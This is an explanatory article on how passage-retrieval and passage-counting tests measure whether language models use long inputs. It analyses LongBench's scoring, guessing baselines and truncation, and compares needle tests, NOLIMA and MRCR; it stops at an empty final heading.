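# Passage-retrieval and passage-counting tests of whether language models use long contexts

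## What are passage-retrieval and passage-counting tests?

Passage-retrieval and passage-counting tests measure how well a language model handles a long input. Both fill the input with many passages. In passage retrieval, the model gets a description of one passage and must name that passage. In passage counting, some passages appear more than once, and the model must state how many different ones there are. Both tests are easy to build and grade because a short program can assemble them at almost any length and each item has a single short answer.

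*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) included both tests in a benchmark (a fixed collection of test items) that covers 21 tasks in English and Chinese. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 71.0 out of 100 on English retrieval and 4.5 on counting. Whether the high score is evidence that the model uses its whole input, or the low score is evidence that it does not, depends on what each task requires. Judging this takes some background on how models process text.

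### Tokens, attention and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* estimates that 128,000 tokens are about 100,000 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, compares it to a working memory, separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training, and notes that the model's response also counts towards the limit. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), whoever runs the model can set the limit lower than the model allows, and an input beyond the limit may cause errors or odd behaviour.

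These windows have grown quickly, from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then 1 million and even 10 million, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). For 2026 models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one of 1 million.

Attention is the operation a model uses at each token to draw information from earlier tokens. For the current token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a similar list, the key, for every earlier token. It converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses those weights to average a third set of lists, the values, which carry the content of the earlier tokens. A model has many attention heads, which are units that do this in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The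 keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes its answer, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) explains that a standard model needs this cache to write efficiently. The cache grows with every token of input.

Because the weights add up to 1, all tokens compete for a fixed total. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives a formula for the weight that lands on the evidence, meaning the text that holds the answer. In slightly simpler notation it is

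$$w = \frac{e^{E}}{e^{E} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + \dots + e^{r_n}}$$

with $E$ for the evidence's own score and $r_1$ to $r_n$ for the scores of the $n$ other tokens. Some made-up numbers show how this behaves. Suppose the evidence scores 10 and 1,000 unrelated tokens score 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026 and $e^0$ is 1, the evidence keeps 22,026 parts in 23,026, or 96% of the weight. With 10,000 unrelated tokens it would still keep 69%. But if we return to 1,000 unrelated tokens and add just one more token that also scores 10, the share falls to 49%. A single close rival does more damage here than 9,000 extra tokens of irrelevant text.

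### Accepting a long input and using it

A model with a large context window can accept a long input, but its answer may not draw on the right part of that input, as several experiments showed in 2023. LMSYS Org's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) tested MPT-7B-storywriter, an open model with a claimed context length of 84,000 tokens. When asked for the first topic in a conversation of about 16,000 tokens, the model was right barely half the time.

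In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when that passage came at the very beginning or end. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in a bad position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it got with no passages, when it had to rely on its training. A version of the same model with a context window four times as large did no better on inputs that fit in both windows. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Anthropic still warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

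"Using a long context" can refer to at least three abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

One is reaching a distant token, which means carrying information from far back in the input to the position where the model writes its answer. A model can fail at this simply because the distance is longer than any in its training data.

Another is locating the right text among many candidates. As in the arithmetic above, how closely the other candidates resemble the right text matters more than how far away it is. Liu tested this on small open models by hiding a statement about a "secret code" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the fullest results at long lengths, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 when the surrounding text was neutral filler. When statements in the same format as the evidence replaced the filler, accuracy fell to between 0.11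 and 0.21. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the item in the question, so part of it occurred because the question no longer had one clear answer. Still, the results with filler show that the model could retrieve a statement from 32,000 tokens of text.

The remaining ability is combining information from the whole input. *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, makes a similar distinction in its questions about novels. Some questions require one specific detail, such as the colour of the dress a character wore at a second meeting. Others require a total, such as all the money a character spent on lunch, and a reader who misses one lunch gets the total wrong. The benchmark also treats "state preservation", keeping track of something while working through the input, as a separate ability from retrieval.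 One task that tests it is finding the median of a very long list of numbers.

### Where the tests came from

The retrieval tests of 2023 began as quick checks on methods for extending context windows. Mohtashami and Jaggi had built such a method and tested whether it let a model recover information from far back in its input. Their test, passkey retrieval, hides a random number between 1 and 50,000 at a random position in long filler text that repeats the same few sentences about green grass, a blue sky and a yellow sun. At the end, the model must state the pass key, and the first whole number in its output counts as its answer. LLaMA 7B, trained on inputs of 2,048 tokens, found the key in inputs up to slightly longer than that and failed completely on longer ones. The version with the new method kept finding it in much longer inputs. Because nothing in the filler resembles a pass key, the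 test measures whether a model can access distant text but hardly tests its ability to pick out the right passage.

LMSYS Org adapted the line retrieval test in June 2023 from an earlier Little Retrieval Test. The input is a series of lines in the same form, each with a random name such as "torpid-kid" and a number, and the model must give the number for one named line. Every other line is a distractor, meaning text that resembles the target but isn't the answer. The older test numbered its lines, but smaller models often could not make sense of the numbering, so LMSYS Org switched to names to keep that weakness from affecting the results.

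Liu and colleagues went further in the same direction with key-value retrieval, which removes almost all natural language. They gave the model a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, along with one identifier from the list, and asked it to return that identifier's partner. This tests little besides matching, because the model only has to find an exact copy of a string and read off what follows. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at all three sizes, but several other models struggled with 140 or 300 pairs. *Ruler* (2024), a later benchmark, groups passkey, line and key-value retrieval together as synthetic tests, which means that a program generates them and can make them any length.

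The version best known among developers is the needle test, which hides a short fact (the needle) in long irrelevant text and asks the model to retrieve it. The name comes from *Needle In A Haystack*, code that Greg Kamradt put online in November 2023. The usual setup appears in *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum that builds on Kamradt's code. The irrelevant text is made up of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The needle says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question is what the most fun thing to do there is.

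Kamradt varied length and position together and plotted the results as a grid. The charts in *LLM Context Length Testing* cover 15 lengths and 15 positions for GPT-4, up to 128,000 tokens, and 35 of each for Claude 2.1, up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's recall began to fall in the longer inputs when the target sentence lay between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1's accuracy declined progressively as inputs got longer. The grid is easy to read, but each cell records only whether the model found one sentence, which had little in common with the essays around it.

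### The two LongBench tasks

Unlike all of these, the retrieval task in LongBench requires the model to match meaning and not just a name or a string. For each English item, Bai and colleagues sampled 30 passages at random from Wikipedia, picked one, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo summarize it. The model under test receives the 30 numbered passages, then the summary, and must identify the passage that the summary came from. Because the summary comes after the passages, the model processes all 30 before it gets to the text it has to match.

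A toy version with five passages instead of 30 might look like this:

- Paragraph 1: The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea.
- Paragraph 2: Johannes Kepler published two laws of planetary motion in 1609.
- Paragraph 3: The kiwi is a flightless bird from New Zealand.
- Paragraph 4: Basalt forms when lava rich in iron and magnesium cools quickly.
- Paragraph 5: Merchants of the Hanseatic League ran a trading post in Bergen.

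*Summary: an astronomer's account, from the early seventeenth century, of how the planets move.*

The right answer is "Paragraph 2". Once the model has found that passage, it doesn't need the other four, which are only places where the answer might have been.

Bai and colleagues designed the counting task to create "a more demanding situation" in which a model has to use the full context. To make an item, they first drew a random number M between 17 and 50, the total number of passages in the input, and then a second number N between 2 and M. They selected N different Wikipedia passages, sampled from these M times with replacement, so that the same passage could appear repeatedly, and shuffled the result. The model must say how many different passages the input contains.

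With M = 5 and N = 3, and with the Danube, Kepler and kiwi passages as the three to draw from, an item could come out like this:

- Paragraph 1: The kiwi is a flightless bird from New Zealand.
- Paragraph 2: The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea.
- Paragraph 3: The kiwi is a flightless bird from New Zealand.
- Paragraph 4: Johannes Kepler published two laws of planetary motion in 1609.
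- Paragraph 5: The Danube rises in the Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea.

The right answer is 3. The model has to read every line, since overlooking the one about Kepler would lower the count to 2. The copies match word for word, so the model only has to compare each passage with the others and keep a tally, without understanding anything about rivers or birds. It can write out very little of its work, because the benchmark caps the output at 32 tokens for both tasks and the prompt asks only for the number.

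The sampling step has a wrinkle. Bai and colleagues describe N as the number of unique passages, but random draws with replacement can miss some of the N altogether, and they mention no step that prevents this. In the toy case, five draws from three passages leave out at least one of them 38% of the time. In general the expected number of different passages in the input is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}\right)$$

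which for M = 30 and N = 20 comes to about 16. The correct answer to the question as the prompt puts it is the number of different passages that actually appear, and this can be well below N.

LongBench has 200 English items of each task. The retrieval inputs average 9,289 words, or roughly 310 words per passage, and the counting inputs average 11,141 words. It also has 200 Chinese retrieval items but no Chinese counting task. A companion set, LongBench-E, has 100 English items of each task below 4,000 words, 100 between 4,000 and 8,000, and 100 above 8,000. At The Decoder's words-to-tokens conversion rate, the average inputs in the main English set are about 12,000 tokens for retrieval and 14,000 for counting. Inputs of that length filled most of GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's context window in 2023 but take up a little over 1% of a million-token window.

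## How are the answers scored, and what would guessing earn?

Bai and colleagues list the metric for both tasks as exact-match accuracy, which normally gives a reply 1 if it equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The code they released with the benchmark is looser. For a counting item, it extracts every whole number in the reply, and the score is the fraction of those numbers that equal the correct count. If the correct count is 12, the reply "12" scores 1. The reply "30 paragraphs, 12 unique" scores 0.5 because only one of its two numbers is correct, and "Twelve" scores 0 because it contains no digits.

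The retrieval scorer works the same way. It extracts the number from the correct answer and compares it with every number in the reply, ignoring the word "Paragraph". In the toy example with five passages, "2" would earn full marks, but "Paragraph 2, on Kepler's laws of 1609" would earn only 0.5, because the code treats the year as another answer.

Some replies must have earned partial credit. With 200 items, strict exact matching can only produce scores that are multiples of 0.5, but the published scores for Llama2-7B-chat-4k, a small open model from Meta, are 2.1 on counting and 9.8 on English retrieval.

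A reply that lists all 30 paragraph numbers always earns 1/30, which is also what a single random guess earns on average, so this scoring doesn't reward hedging. The rule also penalizes models that give the right answer but mention other numbers along the way.

### Replies that include reasoning

The 32-token output limit allows about 25 words, which is plenty for a model that follows the prompt and gives only the answer. A model that starts by describing the passages one at a time will run out of tokens, and the code will score whatever numbers it has mentioned so far.

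Raising the limit would not solve the problem unless the scorer also changed. Suppose an item has 30 passages, 12 of them distinct, and a model goes through them by number, marks the repeats and ends with "Total: 12". If it mentions no other numbers, its reply contains 31 of them. Two are 12 (the label of the twelfth passage and the final answer), so this correct reply scores 2/31, or 6.5%. If the model had wrongly ended with 13, it would have scored 1/31, or 3.2%.

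A short limit is especially likely to lower the scores of models with a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training and testing such models, describes the usual mistake. An evaluator copies a limit from a setup for models that answer directly, the reasoning uses it up before the model reaches its answer, and the attempt scores zero. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B ran in thinking mode with a limit of 256 tokens, eight times LongBench's. It used all 256 on reasoning, every reply was incomplete, and accuracy was 8.4%. *What Broke & Why* recommends reporting the share of replies that hit the limit alongside every accuracy figure, and raising the limit until that share is close to zero.

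Switching off the thinking mode avoids the cut-off, but the test then measures the model without an ability it would normally use. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long-input tasks, found that thinking substantially improves performance, mainly in models trained to reason this way.

Newer counting tests handle reasoning better because they exclude it from scoring. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) requires the whole final response to match a fixed form, the word "Total" followed by a number. *UNICBench* (2026), a counting benchmark for models that also accept images, looks for a number inside an answer tag. If there is none, it takes a number at the end of the reply or, failing that, the first number it finds. Under either method, a model could go through 30 passages in its reasoning and still get full marks for a correct total.

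### The guessing baselines

A guessing baseline is the score a model would get without reading the passages. For retrieval, one of 30 paragraphs is correct, so a random guess scores 1/30, or 3.3%, on average.

Counting takes more work, because the answer varies from item to item. Assume for now that the answer key holds N, the number of different passages that the program set out to use. The total number of passages, M, is equally likely to be any of the 34 values from 17 to 50. Once M is fixed, N is equally likely to be any of the M − 1 values from 2 to M. A model that always answers with the same number between 2 and 17 names a possible value of N on every item, so it is right with probability 1/(M − 1). Averaging over M gives

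$$\frac{1}{34}\sum_{M=17}^{50}\frac{1}{M-1}=\frac{1}{34}\left(\frac{1}{16}+\frac{1}{17}+\dots+\frac{1}{49}\right)\approx\frac{1.161}{34}\approx 3.4\%$$

Larger constant guesses do worse because some items have too few passages for those counts to be possible. Always answering 30 earns about 1.6%. Knowing M doesn't help either. A model that read M off the number of the last paragraph and reported it as the count, as if nothing were repeated, would be right with probability 1/(M − 1), or 3.4% on average. Under this assumption, no strategy that ignores the repetitions can beat 3.4%.

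But the assumption may be wrong, because the random draws can leave out some of the N passages. When M and N are both 30, only about 19 of the passages appear on average. Bai and colleagues do not specify whether the correct answer is N or the number of different passages present.

If the answer key gives N, and nothing in the construction corrects for missing passages, a model that counted perfectly would match the key only when all N passages happened to appear, in about a third of items. It would score around 33, so a score far above that from any model would show that the key does not simply give N.

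If the answer key gives the number of distinct passages actually present, a perfect counter can score 100, and the guessing baseline also changes. Missing passages reduce the larger counts, so more answers fall in the low teens and just below. The best constant guess is then about 11, which scores roughly 5%. Reporting the total number of passages would almost never be right, because it is correct only when no passage repeats.

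So the baseline for counting is 3.4% or about 5%, depending on the key. Bai and colleagues published neither figure. *Oolong* (2025) is a later benchmark of tasks that require a model to combine information from a long input. It computes a baseline for each type of question by defining a guessing procedure and calculating its expected score.

### The 2023 scores

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on the main set. These are their scores, out of 100, with the guessing baselines for comparison:

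| Model | Counting | English retrieval | Chinese retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 4.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 1.5 | 77.0 | 64.5 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 1.0 | 30.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 2.1 | 9.8 | 0.5 |
| XGen-7B-8k | 2.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| InternLM-7B-8k | 3.0 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| *Guessing* | *3.4 or about 5* | *3.3* | *3.3* |

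With only 200 items per task, luck can move these scores by several points. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{200}}$$

A model that guesses with a 3.4% chance of being right on each item would get about 7 items right on average, and its score would have a standard error of 1.3 points. It would usually get between 2 and 12 items right, for a score between 1.0 and 6.0.

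Seven of the eight counting scores fall in that range. The exception is Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k's 6.5, equivalent to 13 items. A guesser has about a 2% chance of doing that well, but the chance that at least one of eight guessers would is around 15%, so the score is unremarkable against a baseline of 5%. The average over all eight models is 2.9, slightly below what a sensible constant guess would score. None of these scores is good evidence that a model counted anything, and Bai and colleagues call performance on the task "almost random".

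The order of the models on counting therefore means very little. Vicuna has the highest counting score and the second-lowest English retrieval score, while ChatGLM2-6B-32k is best at English retrieval and second-worst at counting. Noise in the counting scores is enough to produce this pattern, so it isn't good evidence of a trade-off between the two abilities. Bai and colleagues found that counting correlated weakly with almost every other task in the benchmark, which they attribute to the near-random scores.

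A score at the guessing level also doesn't show how far off the answers were. On an item with 12 different passages, answers of 11 and 40 both score zero. Oolong gives numerical answers partial credit equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so an answer off by one scores 0.75 and an answer off by ten scores about 0.06. With a rule like this, LongBench could have distinguished a model that missed one passage from one that made up a number.

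English retrieval separates the models much more clearly. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k all score far above the 3.3 expected from guessing. The gap between the top two is less certain, because each score has a standard error of about 3 points and a difference of 6 could be luck. ChatGLM2-6B and Vicuna are indistinguishable from guessing, and InternLM-7B-8k is only slightly above it.

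Bai and colleagues warn against averaging every task in the benchmark into one score, because models tend to score either high or close to zero on the synthetic tasks, which could then dominate the average. Their average for the synthetic category has a similar weakness. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's average of 51.0 isn't close to any of its three task scores, which are 4.5, 71.0 and 77.5.

On LongBench-E, the companion set sorted by length, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 99.0 on retrieval for inputs under 4,000 words, 90.7 between 4,000 and 8,000, and 66.7 above 8,000. Its counting scores were 9.8, 9.5 and 1.1. The decline in retrieval is much too large to be noise. The decline in counting is harder to interpret, because the guessing baseline probably falls with length too. With 17 passages and N as the key, a guess earns 1/16, or 6.3%. With 50 passages it earns 1/49, or 2.0%. If shorter inputs tend to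 have fewer passages, scores will fall as inputs get longer even if no model is counting. Six of the eight models did score lower in the longest group than in the shortest.

### Passages that the models never received

Many of these inputs were longer than the context windows of the models tested. In those cases, Bai and colleagues removed the middle and kept the beginning and the end, each filling half of the window. They did this to keep the instructions and the question, which are usually at the two ends. In a retrieval test, though, this can remove the passage that the model has to find.

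Llama2-7B-chat-4k has a window of about 4,000 tokens, while an average English retrieval input is about 12,000 tokens long. The model would receive roughly the first five passages and the last five. If it could match summaries to passages perfectly, it would find the right one a third of the time. On the remaining items, it could work out that the answer was one of the 20 missing paragraphs and guess, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right. The highest score it could expect is therefore

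$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{20}\approx 37\%$$

The same calculation gives 70% for XGen-7B-8k and InternLM-7B-8k, whose windows are twice as large. Truncation (cutting an input down to fit) therefore kept these three models from approaching 100, and on many items a wrong answer is not evidence about their ability to retrieve text. Truncation doesn't fully explain their scores of 9.8, 8.5 and 6.0, which are far below these reduced limits. Vicuna's low score has another cause, since an average retrieval input fits in its window of about 16,000 tokens.

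Truncation affects counting differently. A model can still get the right answer if the input repeats a few passages so often that each appears in the part the model receives. But if a distinct passage appears only in the discarded middle, the model can't determine the correct count. Even models with 16,000-token windows lost some text. The average counting input fits in that window, but one with 50 passages of average length would be about 21,000 tokens.

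Users of the benchmark soon objected to this method. One discussion on the project's code page, indexed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thudm/longbench issues and pull requests*, is titled "directly cutting from the middle seems unfair". Bai and colleagues tested the effect of truncation by cutting inputs to 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for models that could take more. Averaged over all LongBench tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored higher when they received more of the input.

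Truncation cannot explain scores well below the guessing baseline, because a model can guess without seeing the right passage. Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 0.5 on Chinese retrieval, equivalent to one correct answer in 200, where random guessing would average six or seven. Guessing would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The model may have failed to give paragraph numbers in the expected form, or listed other numbers alongside them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that LongBench scores depend partly on how well a model follows instructions. The setup can also affect scores. Another discussion in the Ecosyste.ms index reports 10.12 for the same model on the same task. The difference of almost 10 points is larger than the gap between most of the weaker models in the table.

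## What does a near-perfect retrieval score show?

In 2023, the best score on LongBench's English retrieval task was 77.0. Small open models have since come close to 100. *Double-P* (2026) proposes a faster form of attention and uses LongBench to check that accuracy doesn't drop. It lists the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B at 97.73 on passage retrieval and Qwen3-8B at 95.46.

At this level the task is hardly useful for ranking models. With 200 items, the two scores have standard errors of about 1.1 and 1.5 points, so the 2.3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even a perfect model would score only 2.3 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B.

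Models reached near-perfect scores on simple needle tests sooner. In *Evaluating Multilingual Long-Context Models for Retrieval and Reasoning*, Agrawal, Dang and colleagues (2024) noted that near-perfect recall had already been reported for Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3. Scores have changed little with longer inputs and slightly harder questions. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) filled inputs with up to a million characters (over 200,000 tokens) of unrelated one-sentence facts and split the information needed for the answer between two of them. For example, one sentence might say that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand and another that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and the question would ask about the wearable from a Mumbai company. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length. *LEAPS* (2026),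 a benchmark for long inputs, found recall tests "mostly saturated" for commercial models at 512,000 tokens.

### What the model must have done

A retrieval score of 97.73, against a guessing baseline of 3.3, shows that the model used information from the passages to answer. The program chooses the target paragraph at random, so the model could not know its number from training. By contrast, a model can sometimes answer questions about real facts from its training.

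The result is more impressive because the summary comes last. The model processes Paragraph 12 before it has any information about which details will matter, so the keys and values it stores for that passage have to include something that a later summary can match. Attention from the summary then has to pick out those entries among about 12,000 tokens. Finally, the model has to connect the matching text with the paragraph's number, which it must output and which may be a few hundred tokens earlier. If any of these steps failed regularly, accuracy would be far below 97%.

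Because a model applies attention in many successive layers, a token near the end of a passage can gather information from the whole passage, and the answer may then draw on that token instead of the original words. A retrieval score doesn't show which of these the model used, which is one reason researchers also test models after deleting part of the key-value cache.

The task also requires little information. Choosing one passage out of 30 takes $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits. If every summary repeated a name found only in the passage it summarized, a model could get a perfect score by registering one word from each passage. That would be 30 words out of an average of 9,289, or 0.3% of the text. Models almost certainly take in more than this, but a perfect score would not by itself prove it.

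### Matching words or matching meaning

Summaries tend to keep the names and technical terms of their source, so a keyword search might be able to find the right passage from those alone. The task may therefore not require matching meaning, even though the summary is new text.

The toy example with five passages shows how this would work. A standard method gives each word in the summary a weight of

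$$\ln\frac{\text{number of passages}}{\text{number of passages containing the word}}$$

and scores each passage by adding up the weights of the words it shares with the summary. Suppose the summary is "Kepler set out two laws governing the motion of planets". The words "Kepler", "two", "laws" and "motion" each occur only in Paragraph 2, so each adds $\ln 5$, or 1.6. With a little more for "of", Paragraph 2 scores 7.4. The runner-up, on the Hanseatic League, scores 1.4 for "of" and "the".

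The summary in the original example, an astronomer's account of how the planets move, contains none of those distinctive words. The same program would choose the paragraph about the kiwi, because it is the only one that contains "from". With 30 full-length passages, nearly all of them would contain "from", and the program would have almost no basis for choosing. How strongly a high LongBench score shows that a model matched meaning therefore depends on how closely GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries kept to the wording of their sources.

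The other 29 passages probably make keyword matching easier, because Bai and colleagues drew them at random from Wikipedia and few will share a topic with the right one. Liu and colleagues also used random passages in a variant of their question-answering experiment. They noted that simple rules, such as counting the words a passage shares with the question, can often identify the right passage in this setting. Every model did better with random passages than with distractors chosen for their relevance to the question, although accuracy still depended on the right passage's position.

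The standard needle test gives the model similar help, since its question repeats much of the needle's wording. *NOLIMA* (2025) is designed to remove this shortcut with questions that share almost no words with their needles, so the model must use general knowledge to connect them. In one needle, a character called Stuart has been vegan for years. A one-hop question, which needs one step of inference, asks who cannot eat fish-based meals. A two-hop question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model must also know that brandade is a dish of salt cod.

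NOLIMA tested 12 models advertised as supporting at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 64.7% at 128,000 tokens. In the cleanest comparison, which changed only the question's wording, Llama 3.3 70B at 32,000 tokens scored 98.5% when the question repeated the needle's words, 56.2% on one-hop questions and 25.9% on two-hop questions. So the model could find the needle in an input of that length, but without matching words it often failed either to find it or to recognize it as relevant.

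The attention formula suggests why longer inputs make this worse. Suppose a word-for-word match gives the evidence a score of 10 and a match in meaning gives it only 7, while all other tokens score 0. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is general:

| Other tokens | Weight on evidence, score 10 | Weight on evidence, score 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 52% |
| 32,000 | 41% | 3% |

With the longer input, the strong match loses a little over half of its weight and the weak match loses about 94%. Real models have many heads and layers that can compensate, so this is a plausible explanation of NOLIMA's results, not a proof.

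Newer models do much better, though not all of them. Banerjee and colleagues reused four of NOLIMA's needles, put each at four depths, and extended the inputs to a million characters. That gives 16 attempts at each length, and the table shows how many were correct when the model had to give only the answer:

| Model | One-hop, 10,000 characters | One-hop, 100,000 | One-hop, 1 million | Two-hop, 10,000 characters | Two-hop, 100,000 | Two-hop, 1 million |
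|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Differences of one or two attempts mean little here, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's results do not depend on differences that small. It answered every one-hop question correctly at all three lengths, while its two-hop score fell from 16 to 6 with the same needles in the same books. Its retrieval would have looked perfect from the one-hop results alone. Gemini 3 Flash had a different problem. It missed five two-hop questions even in the shortest input, but did no worse in the longest. GPT-5 had little trouble with either kind of question, and since it dates from 2025, current frontier models probably do at least as well.

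For comparison, Banerjee and colleagues also tested a search tool in the same experiment. They converted each line and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and ranked the lines by similarity to the question. This found the needles fairly efficiently for one-hop questions. For two-hop questions, the search had to return about 1,900 of 10,000 characters to be sure of including the needle, and more than 202,000 of a million, so it could narrow the text only to about a fifth. GPT-5 found the right character in 15 of 16 cases at the longer length, which is good evidence that it was doing more than this kind of similarity matching.

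Small models still do poorly on NOLIMA. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% on NOLIMA at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a question-answering task from the Ruler benchmark, the same model drops only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same range. Its NOLIMA score is already low at 4,000 tokens, so length is only part of the problem.

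### Averages over positions

LongBench places the right paragraph at random among the 30 and reports a single average, so a model can score well overall and still do worse when that paragraph is in one part of the input. Qwen3-8B scores 95.46, but if all its errors came when the right paragraph was among the middle ten, its accuracy there would be about 86%.

The 2023 results of Liu and colleagues are the best-known case of uneven accuracy. These are two models' scores, in per cent, with 20 passages in the input and the answer in one of five places. The averages are over those five places:

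| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 58.0 | 48.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has a higher average score than Claude-1.3 but a lower worst score. Its average also doesn't show that it did worse at two positions than with no passages. For this reason, Liu and colleagues argued that claiming a model uses long contexts robustly requires showing a small gap between its scores at the best and worst positions. The gap was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 4 for Claude-1.3.

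"Lost in the Middle" also tested placing the question both before and after the passages, so that the model would know what to look for as it processed them. This made key-value retrieval almost perfect but barely changed the pattern in question answering. Some key-value retrieval failures therefore came from the model learning too late which item mattered. Models face the same difficulty on LongBench.

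The strongest recent models have no visible weak position on easy questions. Banerjee and colleagues tested one-hop questions at 15 lengths, with the needle at the start, one third or two thirds of the way in, or at the end. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 240 questions correctly when asked for the answer alone. An average of 100% means no tested position scored lower than the others, although the test reused the same four needles throughout.

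This does not extend to every model or task. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. The work on RoPE modulation directly tries to reduce the effect of position in small models. RoPE is a common way to encode each token's position in the input, and the method adjusts it according to the question. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's NOLIMA score from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. The model therefore missed some needles because of how it handled position, but most of the shortfall remained.

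### Many near-identical candidates

Word matching is not enough when several passages match equally well. Multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, deliberately creates this situation. The input is a long conversation in which a user asks for essays, poems and other pieces on various topics, and a model supplies them. At the end, the model under test must reproduce one particular piece. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, trace the task to Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. The task later became the basis for the benchmarks Michelangelo (2024) and OpenAI-MRCR (2025).

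OpenAI's version repeats the same request two, four or eight times. The conversation might contain eight poems about the sea, and the model might have to return the third. The words "poem" and "sea" match all eight, and if they match equally well, the attention formula gives each poem at most an eighth of the weight. Only their order distinguishes the poems, and they aren't numbered like the paragraphs in LongBench, so the model has to work out which one is third.

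A model that found the group of poems but could not tell their order would have to pick one at random. It would be right 50% of the time with two needles, 25% with four and 12.5% with eight. A score of 50% would be no better than chance with two needles but well above chance with eight, so an MRCR score means little without the number of needles.

*LEAPS* reports that commercial models still differ on MRCR at 512,000 tokens, even though nearly all of them have reached the ceiling on simpler recall tests. It classes MRCR as a test of recall alone, which is reasonable in that the answer is a copy of one passage. But a model asked for the third poem will return the fourth if it overlooks the first, so a correct answer depends on more of the input than in a needle test.

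Jain and Velingker, who call ordinary needle tests "local" for this reason, ran an experiment that separates finding a match from establishing that there are no others. They gave models lists of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and asked for a run of consecutive strings that met conditions such as containing particular letters. One prompt asked for any such run and another asked for all of them. Each list had exactly one, so both prompts had the same correct answer. Most models in a group that included GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much less accurate when asked for all. Jain and Velingker attribute this to the need to rule out every other run. But Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate when asked for all, so the change of wording must have affected at least one model in some other way.

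LongBench's retrieval task also doesn't test whether a model can recognize that no passage fits. A model that always chooses the closest match can get a perfect score, but it would also name a paragraph if the right one were missing. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tested this by removing the target from some inputs and giving credit only to models that both answered when the target was present and declined when it was missing. GPT-4o had the best scores for understanding and reasoning but ranked lower on this test.

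### Why easy tests are still useful

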